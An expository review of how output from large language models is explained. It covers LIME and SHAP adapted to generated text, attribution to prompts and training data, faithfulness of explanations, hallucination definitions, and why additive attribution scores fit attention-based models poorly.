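# Explaining the output of large language and multimodal models: attribution, sources of knowledge and hallucination

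## What is there to explain in a generated answer?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops methods for making the output of AI systems understandable to people. Its best-known methods date from the 2010s, when most work on language relied on classifiers, which take an input, such as a film review, and return one label with one score. Large language models instead answer a user's question with a paragraph or several pages of text. Some of the facts in that text may come from a document the user pasted in, others from the model's training, and a few may have no identifiable source. Multimodal models also accept images or sound, which could have shaped the answer too.

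### From a table of probabilities to a paragraph

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, based on the words so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and feeds the longer phrase back into the model. If it picks "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The program repeats this until the answer is complete.

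The units are in fact tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens mostly match words, but a German title of 12 words in the same textbook comes to 27 tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. For an answer of T tokens y₁ to y_T, given a prompt x:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

For "all the" this is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Long answers have extremely small probabilities, so researchers usually work with the logarithm of this number, called the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. For "all the" the log-probability is −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. Values closer to zero mean a more likely text.

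A model answers questions with the same loop. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, then does the same for "Darwin" once "Charles" is in place. The model learns to do this in pretraining, when a program has it predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, after each error. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Later stages of training teach the model to follow instructions, match human preferences and reason. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its parameters alone, without a document in its input. The parameters do not record which text a given piece of this knowledge came from.

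At any single step, a language model is a classifier with every token in its vocabulary as a possible label. A whole answer is harder to explain because it takes many steps. An answer of 200 tokens comes from 200 probability tables, each of which depends on the tokens drawn before it, and a second run of the same prompt may produce a different text. Different texts can also give the same answer, as "Darwin wrote it" and "The author was Charles Darwin" do. Someone who wants an explanation therefore has to decide whether to explain a token, a sentence or the fact that both sentences state.

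### LIME and SHAP

This choice does not arise with LIME and SHAP, the two methods most people associate with explainable AI, because they explain only a classifier's score. Both are input attribution methods, which give each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It treats the classifier f as a black box and needs only to run it. For a text x, the procedure makes many copies with random words deleted and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then gives every copy z a weight according to how close it is to the original. Finally it fits a surrogate model g, a simple linear formula with one coefficient per word, that imitates the classifier on these copies:

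$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here z′ represents the copy as a row of ones and zeros that mark each word as present or absent, and G is the set of simple models allowed. D is a distance between texts, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. The term Ω penalises complexity. For text, it caps the number of words that can have a coefficient, and these coefficients are the explanation.

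Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a flaw that test accuracy had not revealed. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which belong to the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also noted that if a classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the text being explained, there may be no linear surrogate that describes it correctly.

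Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of one form, a base value plus one number per input:

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

They asked for three properties. The numbers must add up to the classifier's actual score, a part that is absent must get zero, and if the classifier changes so that a part contributes more (or as much) whatever else is present, its number must not fall. Only one set of numbers satisfies all three, the Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game. SHAP, their method, is a way of estimating them. With F for the set of all words and f(S) for the score when only the words in S are present:

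$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in score when word i is added to the words in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those words come before word i. The Shapley value of a word is therefore the average effect of adding it, over all possible orders.

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives an empty text a score of 0.5, "not" 0.4, "bad" 0.1 and "not bad" 0.7, where 1 is entirely positive. The two words can be added to the empty text in either order.

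| Order of arrival | Effect of "not" | Effect of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.7 − 0.1 = +0.6 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.25 | −0.05 |

The base value and the two averages add up to 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.7, the score of the full text. The −0.05 for "bad" is the average of a large decrease and a large increase in the score, so a single number per word can hide large effects that nearly cancel out.

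LIME can give a different result on the same four scores. If each deleted word halves a copy's weight, the fitted coefficients are about +0.37 for "not" and +0.07 for "bad", so "bad" now counts as mildly positive, and the surrogate gives the full text 0.62 instead of 0.7. With equal weights, the coefficients match the Shapley values, but the surrogate's score for the full text drops to about 0.53. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME because its weights are a matter of judgement and, with the usual choices, the numbers need not add up to the score. They worked out the weighting that makes the same regression return Shapley values. An exact calculation requires running the classifier on every combination of words, and the number of combinations doubles with each added word. Two words need four runs and twenty need more than a million, so in practice SHAP works from samples.

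Everything above assumes a function f that returns one number. To get such a number from a generated answer, someone must choose a scalarizer, a function that turns the text into a number. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) raised the general difficulty early in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto of 27 open problems. They wrote that existing methods were "mostly limited to classification and regression problems" (regression is the prediction of a quantity) and that generative models needed completely new ones. Size made the problem harder, because the methods need a lot of computation to handle billions of parameters, and a single neuron in such a network can respond to several unrelated things. They considered mechanistic interpretability a promising approach. It attempts to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network, and had by then shown results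 on small models and toy problems.

### Five questions in one

Someone who asks why a classifier gave a particular output is nearly always asking about the input. The same question about a language model can mean at least five different things. Suppose a user pastes in an article about the Moon, asks for the Moon's diameter and gets the answer "3,475 kilometres".

The user may want to know which parts of the prompt mattered, for instance whether the model would have answered in miles if the question had used American spelling. This is input attribution. Context attribution applies the same idea to supplied documents, for instance to find which sentence of the pasted article the figure came from. Someone in a copyright dispute, or tracing an error to its origin, will care more about the training data and want the examples that made the model give this answer. Researchers call this training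 data attribution. An engineer may want to know the mechanism, that is, which internal components recalled the figure or copied it from the article. Many users will simply ask the model, which will write a self-explanation, an account of why it gave the answer.

Surveys divide the field in similar ways. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) reports a scheme by Singh and colleagues that treats input attribution, written explanations, step-by-step reasoning and grounding in retrieved documents as explanations of a single output. The scheme treats internal mechanisms and the influence of training data as explanations of the model as a whole. This division doesn't quite fit the Moon example, where a copyright lawyer would ask how training data influenced one particular answer.

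The five questions can also have different answers for the same output. The article may contain the figure, but the model might have produced the same figure from parametric knowledge without it, and the self-explanation may still cite the article. This is easy to miss because a language model's output already reads like an explanation. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) notes that "the mere presence of an answer does not constitute an explanation of its reasoning."

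### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces the person who reads it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers were confusing the two and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

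Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test its faithfulness, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation is not enough either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

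They also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short of the full model leaves something out, so there will always be an input where it fails. It is more useful to ask how far an explanation holds for a given model, task or kind of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that a check on an explanation must be capable of refuting it. Some methods fail such a check. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that an explanation method explains nothing about a model if it gives the same output after the model's weights are replaced with random numbers.

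The gap between faithfulness and plausibility matters most for self-explanations, because language models are good at writing fluent, convincing prose. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their training favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and that most evaluations of self-explanations also measure plausibility. A faithful explanation can still contain falsehoods, since it may accurately describe how a model reasoned from a false claim about the Moon.

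### What caused a statement and what supports it

The word "attribution" is similarly ambiguous. Specialists in fact-checking use it to mean finding a source that supports a statement, while specialists in training data use it to mean finding the examples that made the model produce the statement. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) called the first kind corroborative and the second contributive, and wrote one definition that covers both. Given a set Z of pieces of the answer, a collection D of possible sources, a scoring function v and a threshold α, an attribution is any pair of one piece and one source that v scores at α or higher.

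Corroboration and contribution differ in v and D. For corroboration, v measures whether the source states or implies the piece of text, and the source can come from anywhere. A NASA fact sheet that gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres is a supporting passage even if it was not in the model's training data. For contribution, v measures how much a source affected the output, and D is typically the training data. A document that passes this test is an influential example, and it may not mention the Moon. Worledge and colleagues note that such methods can flag training texts whose content is irrelevant to the output.

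The two kinds of attribution complement each other. A citation that supports a sentence indicates that the sentence is probably true, but doesn't explain why the model wrote it. Fact-checking therefore does little to help a developer find out why the model produced a false sentence. A list of influential training examples can help explain the sentence, but their influence is not evidence that it is true. On one account, legal drafting needs both sources showing that a generated document complies with local law and a record of the training documents from which the model borrowed its concepts. A single document can also provide both kinds of attribution. If a training document matches the output word for word and strongly influenced it, that is good evidence that the model memorised the document.

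The same issue arises on a smaller scale with documents supplied to the model. A chatbot may link a sentence in its answer to a passage that supports the sentence but played no part in producing it.

### Two kinds of hallucination

Some statements have causes but no support. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the supplied material does not support. These two faults need different checks. Checking whether a statement is false about the world requires reference works or experts, while checking whether the given text supports it requires reading that text. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) calls the two faults "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination", and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the same division. In this usage, "faithfulness" means that a generated text stays true to its source, as the older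 *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines it. It has no bearing on whether an explanation of the answer is faithful.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, measures hallucination only against the model's input and training data, so a false answer is not always a hallucination. In one of its examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. The answer is out of date, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. Answering Cape Town, which has never hosted the games, would be a hallucination. A true answer can also be a hallucination if it contradicts the input. In another example, a document states that the 2024 games took place on Mars, and the model hallucinates if it answers "Paris" when asked where they took place according to the document.

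This definition is useful because outdated and invented facts need different fixes. Access to newer documents helps with the first, and being willing to decline to answer helps with the second. But the definition is hard to apply when outsiders cannot search the training data. Bang and colleagues had to use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it, and they had to invent nonexistent things to test whether models would make up facts. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition also determines what a benchmark measures, and so affects every reported rate. A hallucination rate means little unless the type of hallucination counted is specified.

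Pure inventions are the hardest answers to trace to a source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Searching the training data for a document behind each of those dates would be a waste of time, because the cause is statistical. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so it has little to learn from when a birthday appears only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate from this. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if every document it trained on was correct.

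## How can LIME and SHAP be applied to text instead of labels?

LIME and SHAP can explain a generated answer only after a function called a scalarizer turns the text, or the model's probabilities for it, into a number. Developers have done this in three main ways, and the choice can change which part of a prompt ranks as most important.

### Getting a number from an answer

One option is to treat each token of the answer as a separate classification. PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, works this way. It groups the prompt into spans of tokens and gives every span a score for each output token, so an answer of 200 tokens comes with 200 maps of the prompt. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) object that such maps are hard to interpret, because the reader has to choose an output token and each span has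 many scores. The maps can also mislead someone who looks at the wrong token. In the answer "Charles Darwin", the token "Darwin" is almost certain once "Charles" has been written, so its map may be nearly blank even if a document in the prompt supplied the name.

Another option is to keep the original answer fixed and calculate how likely the model would be to write it after each deletion. For this, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

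$$S(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the prompt after a deletion, and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the original answer. Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods, takes the sum instead of the average. This doesn't change the ranking, because the length of the answer is fixed. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which a user measures how one part of a prompt, the place name "Palm Coast", affects a chosen output. The user can do this with LIME, two versions of SHAP or simple deletion.

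One number for the whole answer is easier to read than 200 maps, but it doesn't show which tokens lost probability. Computing it also requires access to the model's probabilities, and many commercial services return only text. Even a service that lists the few most likely tokens at each step may not be enough, because a deletion can make one of the original tokens too unlikely to appear on the list.

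The remaining option needs only text. The model writes a new answer to the shortened prompt, and a second program measures how similar that answer is to the original one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried five such measures. The simplest turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the two embeddings. BERTScore matches up individual tokens in the two answers by comparing their embeddings. Two closely related measures, BARTScore and SUMM, use a second language model to calculate how probable the original answer is given the new one. The fifth estimates whether one answer logically implies the other.

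Similarity measures do not distinguish important changes from trivial ones. If a new answer differs from the original only in giving the wrong diameter for the Moon, a similarity measure may rate the two as almost identical. A trivial change can also lower the score a lot. In a diagram of the method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a model answers the question "Where was Beyoncé born?" with "She was born and raised in Houston". Removing "and raised" from the source text changes the answer to "She was born in Houston" and lowers its score from 1.0 to 0.4, although it answers the question just as well.

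### A worked example

Averaging the change in log-probability over all tokens can rank parts of a prompt in a surprising order, even when every number is correct. Suppose a prompt contains an article about the Moon and an instruction to write in a formal style. The model answers in 20 tokens, one of which determines the diameter it gives. Deleting the sentence that contains the diameter lowers the log-probability of that token by 4.0 and leaves the other 19 unchanged, for an average drop of 0.2. Deleting the style instruction lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.3, so the style instruction ranks higher.

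| Deleted part | Drop at the decisive token | Drop at each other token | Total drop | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Style instruction | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 0.3 |

The style instruction ranks first on average. But if the decisive token originally had a probability of 90%, removing the source sentence lowers that to under 2%, while removing the instruction lowers it only to 67%. Someone who wants to know where the figure came from would consider the source sentence far more important.

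The ranking shows which part did more to make this exact wording likely, which is a different question from the one about the figure. The difference grows with the length of the answer. If the answer had 200 tokens and the deletions affected individual tokens as before, the source sentence's average drop would shrink to 0.02, while the instruction's would stay at 0.3.

Scoring only the decisive token reverses the ranking, with 4.0 for the source sentence and 0.3 for the instruction, but someone has to know which token to choose. A similarity measure might not help, because the model may change only one number without the source sentence but rephrase everything without the instruction. Instructions can also be left out of the scoring, but the same problem can arise between two sentences of the article if one supplies a fact and the other influences the phrasing.

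### How MExGen works

Monteiro Paes and colleagues, at Harvard and IBM, built MExGen, a system for prompts that contain long texts, such as a news article to summarise. It accepts any of the scalarizers above except PartitionSHAP's separate maps. It first uses a grammar parser to split the text into units, which can be paragraphs, sentences, phrases of up to ten words, or single words. Users can exclude units that do not interest them. In the question-answering tests, for instance, the researchers scored only the supplied passage, not the question or the general instructions.

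MExGen then scores the large units, usually sentences, by deleting some of them and running the model again. Deletion can make the text unnatural, so the researchers also tried having another model fill the gaps with suitable words, but found no measurable benefit.

Next, MExGen splits only the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words and scores everything again, which keeps the number of units manageable. An article of 40 sentences with 20 words each has 800 words. If MExGen splits the top three sentences into words and leaves the other 37 whole, it has 97 units to score. However, it can miss an important word in a sentence that scored low in the first round, because it doesn't split that sentence.

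MExGen offers three methods for scoring units, each requiring computation that grows in proportion to the number of units. Leave-one-out deletes each unit separately and scores it by the resulting drop in the scalarizer's value.

Like LIME, C-LIME fits a linear surrogate, but it uses far fewer shortened copies of the text. LIME makes thousands of copies by default, regardless of the text's length, while C-LIME makes about five or ten per unit of text. LIME may delete any number of units at a time, but C-LIME deletes at most two or three so that the copies stay close to the original.

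L-SHAP is an approximation to Shapley values that considers only a unit's neighbours. For unit s, with N_s for the one or two units on either side of it, the score is:

$$\xi_s=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{\substack{A\subseteq N_s\\ |A|\le K}}\binom{|N_s|}{|A|}^{-1}\Bigl[S\bigl(x^{(A)}\bigr)-S\bigl(x^{(A\cup\{s\})}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The term x^(A) is the prompt without the units in A. The bracket is the extra drop from deleting s when the units in A are already gone. The formula averages this drop over the ways of deleting no neighbours, one neighbour and so on up to K, which was 2 in the experiments. Unlike exact Shapley values, L-SHAP doesn't account for distant units, such as a sentence at the end of an article that repeats a fact from the beginning.

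### Comparing the methods by deletion

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on two collections of news articles to summarise, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The models were small or old by current standards: DistilBART (306 million parameters), Flan-T5-Large (770 million), Llama-3-8B-Instruct (8 billion) and Flan-UL2 (20 billion). They used 500 or 1,000 examples for each combination of model and dataset.

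To compare explanations, the researchers deleted units from the highest-ranked down until 20% of the tokens were gone, measuring how far the scalarizer's value fell as more text was removed. The area under the resulting curve is larger if an explanation ranks the most influential text highest.

| Dataset | Model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
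| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

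The numbers are comparable only within a row. The researchers had access to log-probabilities for DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large, and used the SUMM similarity measure for the other two models. They added up PartitionSHAP's maps for all the output tokens to get a single map.

All three MExGen methods beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. The exception is Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail, where MExGen was ahead only for the top 5% of tokens. PartitionSHAP deletes larger pieces of text at once, and the researchers suggest this may help it find larger changes later in the curve.

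Leave-one-out, the simplest method, is never more than 2.5 points behind the best MExGen score, which suggests that much of MExGen's advantage comes from how it divides the text rather than the formula it then applies. But the formula can still matter. Captum's version of LIME did clearly worse than C-LIME on DistilBART's XSUM summaries, although both had the same units and number of runs. The researchers could not test Captum on the other models because it either did not support them or had no access to their probabilities. The same restriction applies to ContextCite, a related method that fits a surrogate to the sentences of supplied documents.

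The choice of scalarizer changed the rankings considerably. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how well the rankings from different scalarizers agreed, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. For C-LIME on XSUM with DistilBART, agreement was 0.68 to 0.95 among the five similarity measures, but only 0.43 to 0.58 between those measures and log-probability. For L-SHAP on SQuAD with Flan-T5-Large, the corresponding ranges were 0.77 to 0.89 and 0.44 to 0.47. A user who switches from log-probability to a similarity measure because a service returns only text may therefore get a noticeably different explanation of the same answer.

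Each scalarizer generally did best when the test used that same scalarizer to measure the change in the output. Log-probability did well with every measure tested, so the researchers recommend it where it is available. They consider BERTScore the closest substitute where it is not.

They also asked two models to explain themselves by listing the numbered units that mattered most for a summary. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, scored 10.5 on XSUM, against 12.7 for C-LIME. The gap was smaller on CNN/Daily Mail, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 13.5 and C-LIME 14.1. The smaller Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct scored 9.5 on XSUM when log-probability was the measure, about half of C-LIME's 18.9. These comparisons favour MExGen somewhat, because it ranked the units after testing how deletions changed the scalarizer's output, while the models had to rank them without any such trials.

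### What 88 people thought

The researchers then showed highlighted articles to 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. The articles came from ten XSUM examples, each with a summary by DistilBART. Participants compared pairs of explanations and chose the one that better explained how the model had produced the summary.

Participants chose BERTScore over log-probability by 57% to 35%, and the rest saw no difference. When asked which explanation they preferred, they chose BERTScore by 64% to 31%. In the first version of the paper, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) noted that the automated tests had not shown this advantage. Participants also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had nearly equal scores in the deletion tests. They had no significant preference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP, even though one scored 13.6 and the other 9.4 in the deletion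 test on the same model and dataset.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that in some cases a user may lose nothing by seeing only a model's text. The study is weak evidence for that. Participants saw the article, the summary and the highlights, but not what happened inside DistilBART, so they could only judge how plausible each explanation looked. The researchers acknowledge that the study measured perceptions and not necessarily fidelity. BERTScore compares the meaning of two texts, and its highlights may simply be closer to what a human reader would have marked.

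### The cost of more runs

MExGen uses only neighbours and small deletions because exact Shapley values for n units take 2ⁿ runs, or more than a billion for 30 sentences. Most programs therefore draw a limited number of random orders, add the units one at a time in each order and average the effects. This is still slow when a language model must write an answer at every step.

*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) timed SHAP on answers to questions about ten documents, using 100 random orders and two models from Google's T5 family on a single A100 graphics processor. The standard procedure took 12 to 20 hours per example, and the paper's faster method reduced this to about an hour or less.

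TextGenSHAP saves time partly by scoring documents first and then looking only at the sentences and words of the important ones, much as MExGen does. The rest of the speedup comes from reusing earlier answers. A language model normally needs one pass through its network for each token it writes. TextGenSHAP stores the model's answers to other shortened prompts and checks, in a single pass, whether the model would give one of them again. It often would, because deleting a few words usually doesn't change the answer. With only ten random orders, the standard procedure took about two hours for the larger model, T5-XXL, and TextGenSHAP took five minutes.

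TextGenSHAP also treats the parts of the prompt as voters in an election among all the answers the model generates, rather than measuring everything against one original answer. A part gets credit for an answer whenever adding it makes that answer more probable. Users do not have to specify the candidate answers beforehand.

Scoring whole documents took less than ten seconds with another model, T5-FiD, which processes each document separately before it writes an answer. The program can therefore process the documents once and then vary only which of them the model may use. This shortcut depends on the model's design and on full access to it, so users of a commercial service could not apply it.

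Enouen and colleagues used Shapley values to re-sort the documents that a search system had retrieved for a set of factual questions. The area under the recall curve, which measures how early the relevant documents appear in the list, rose from 84.23 to 88.53. Sorting by the model's attention weights gave almost the same result, 88.35, with much less computation, because the model already calculates those weights when it processes a text.

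### When the answer changes every time

The proofs of Shapley values' guarantees assume that the same input always gets the same score. A language model that draws its tokens at random breaks this assumption. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows which guarantees still hold.

The scores no longer have to add up. Take a prompt with two parts, a and b, and let the score be the similarity to the original answer. The full prompt scores 1.0, the empty prompt 0.2 and b alone 0.6. The calculation needs the score for a alone twice, once for the effect of adding a to the empty prompt and once for the effect of adding b to a. If the model gives the same answer both times and scores 0.6, both parts get 0.4, and the total is 0.8, exactly the difference between the full and the empty prompt. But suppose the second answer is different and scores 0.4:

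$$\phi_a=\tfrac12(0.6-0.2)+\tfrac12(1.0-0.6)=0.4,\qquad \phi_b=\tfrac12(0.6-0.2)+\tfrac12(1.0-0.4)=0.5$$

The total is now 0.9, and b looks more important than a only because of a chance difference between two answers to the same prompt.

Naudot and colleagues compared four ways of doing the calculation. The numbers of runs below follow from their formulas for a prompt with ten parts.

| Method | Runs for ten parts | Scores add up | Equal parts get equal scores | Parts without effect get zero |
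|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, new answer every time | 10,240 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values, stored answers | 1,024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values in a sliding window of three parts | 64 | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" entries in the first row apply only if the measured scores happen to be equal. A part that has no effect on average can still get a nonzero score, because the model's answers with and without it will differ by chance.

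Storing the first answer to each shortened prompt and reusing it restores all three guarantees and reduces the number of runs. Naudot and colleagues warn that this can make the model seem less random to users than it is. The scores are consistent with one set of stored answers, and another set might give different scores. Averaging several answers to each shortened prompt makes the scores more stable but multiplies the number of runs, and the scores' total can still be slightly off.

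Log-probabilities largely avoid this problem because the probability of a fixed answer does not depend on which tokens the model samples. With similarity measures, researchers usually make the model choose the most likely token at every step, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues did. The resulting explanations describe the model in that setting, which may differ from the one users have.

Naudot and colleagues tried the four methods on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a little randomness in its answers. The prompts listed a patient's symptoms, each treated as one part, and asked for the likely disease. As the number of symptoms varied, Shapley values from stored answers stayed closest to those from fresh answers. Leave-one-out fluctuated the most, with the sliding window in between. From four to ten symptoms, the time for full Shapley values grew exponentially, while the time for the two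 shortcuts grew roughly in proportion to the number of symptoms. The researchers expect computation to be a bigger obstacle with models that reason at length before they answer.

LIME's results also vary because it chooses at random which words to delete. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) measures how much they vary. gSMILE is a version of LIME that explains the distance between two answers. It edits the prompt, has the model write a new answer and calculates how far the words of the old answer would have to move to become those of the new one, in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. A linear surrogate then estimates how much each word of the prompt contributes to this distance. The result shows which words change the answer, but not whether they make it more accurate or merely longer.

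Dehghani and colleagues repeated the analysis ten times for the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", using 64 edited prompts each time. The standard deviation of a word's score was 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.033 for Claude 2.1 and 0.066 for Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models have since replaced all three. In another test, they added an irrelevant token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the sets of important words before and after. The overlap was 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.45 for the other two, where 1 means the sets are identical.

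The surrogates also fitted imperfectly, even though the question has only six words and so allows only 64 combinations of words to keep or delete. With one coefficient per word and 32 edited prompts, they explained about 70% of the variation in the distances for all three models, and using more edits did not improve this figure.

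## Can one score per word describe what a language model does?

One score per word describes a model accurately only if the words' separate effects add up to their combined effect. In the earlier "not bad" example, "not" alone lowers the classifier's starting score of 0.5 by 0.1 and "bad" alone lowers it by 0.4, so adding these effects predicts a score of 0.0 for the pair. The classifier gives the pair 0.7. The difference of 0.7 is an interaction, the part of the words' combined effect that their separate effects don't account for.

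Shapley values split this interaction equally between the words. Adding half of it, 0.35, to −0.1 gives the 0.25 for "not", and adding the other half to −0.4 gives the −0.05 for "bad". The total is right for the full text, but for the shorter texts the same scores give 0.75 for "not" alone and 0.45 for "bad" alone, both 0.35 too high.

LIME and the other methods with the same additive form share this weakness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that Integrated Gradients is one of them. It adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature as the input changes from a neutral baseline to its actual value. Changing the scale of the score would not help with "not bad", because on any scale each word alone lowers the score and the pair raises it.

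### Attention takes averages

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that use attention to combine information from different tokens. An attention layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called its value vector, and gives each token a weight. A function called softmax ensures that the weights are positive and sum to one. The layer then outputs the weighted average of the value vectors.

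Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proved that this averaging conflicts with additive scores. Take a text that consists of the word "perfect" k times. Every token has the same value vector v and the same weight, 1/k, so the output of the attention layer is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\,v=v$$

for any k. The rest of the network receives the same input for "perfect" as for "perfect perfect perfect", so it has to give both the same score. An additive model in which "perfect" is worth 1.5 has to give them 1.5 and 4.5.

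Their proposition concerns a classifier with two classes whose output F is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The classifier is a transformer with one layer and no positional embeddings, the numbers that tell a transformer where in the text each token stands. No choice of parameters can make such a network satisfy

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(t_i)$$

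for every text up to a maximum length of two or more tokens. Here b is a constant and w_i(t_i) is the score of token t_i at position i. The only exceptions are functions that give every text the same output or depend on nothing but the first token.

Adding more layers does not change this. If all tokens enter a layer with the same vector, they all leave it with the same vector, regardless of the number of tokens, and the same is true of the next layer. The proof also covers models like GPT-2, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because an average of fewer identical vectors is still the same vector.

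The proof does not cover positional embeddings, which real models have. Leemann and colleagues accept that a network could in theory use them to tell texts of different lengths apart, but argue that it would then have to undo the averaging for every possible text, and that there are far too many texts for a network of realistic size. This argument is plausible but unproven. The proof also needs texts that consist only of one repeated token. BERT, an older model that many classifiers build on, normally has a special token at the start of every text. With that token, each extra "perfect" does shift the average a little.

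Much therefore depends on the experiments, which used unmodified models with positional embeddings. The researchers generated texts of about 15 words from a ten-word vocabulary, labelled them by an additive rule, and trained BERT, its smaller relative DistilBERT and GPT-2 on them. They then tested the models on repetitions of the word "perfect". A simple network without attention learned the rule fairly well, but the transformers gave almost the same output regardless of the number of repetitions, and extra layers made no difference. When the researchers explained these outputs with SHAP, the scores for "perfect" were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

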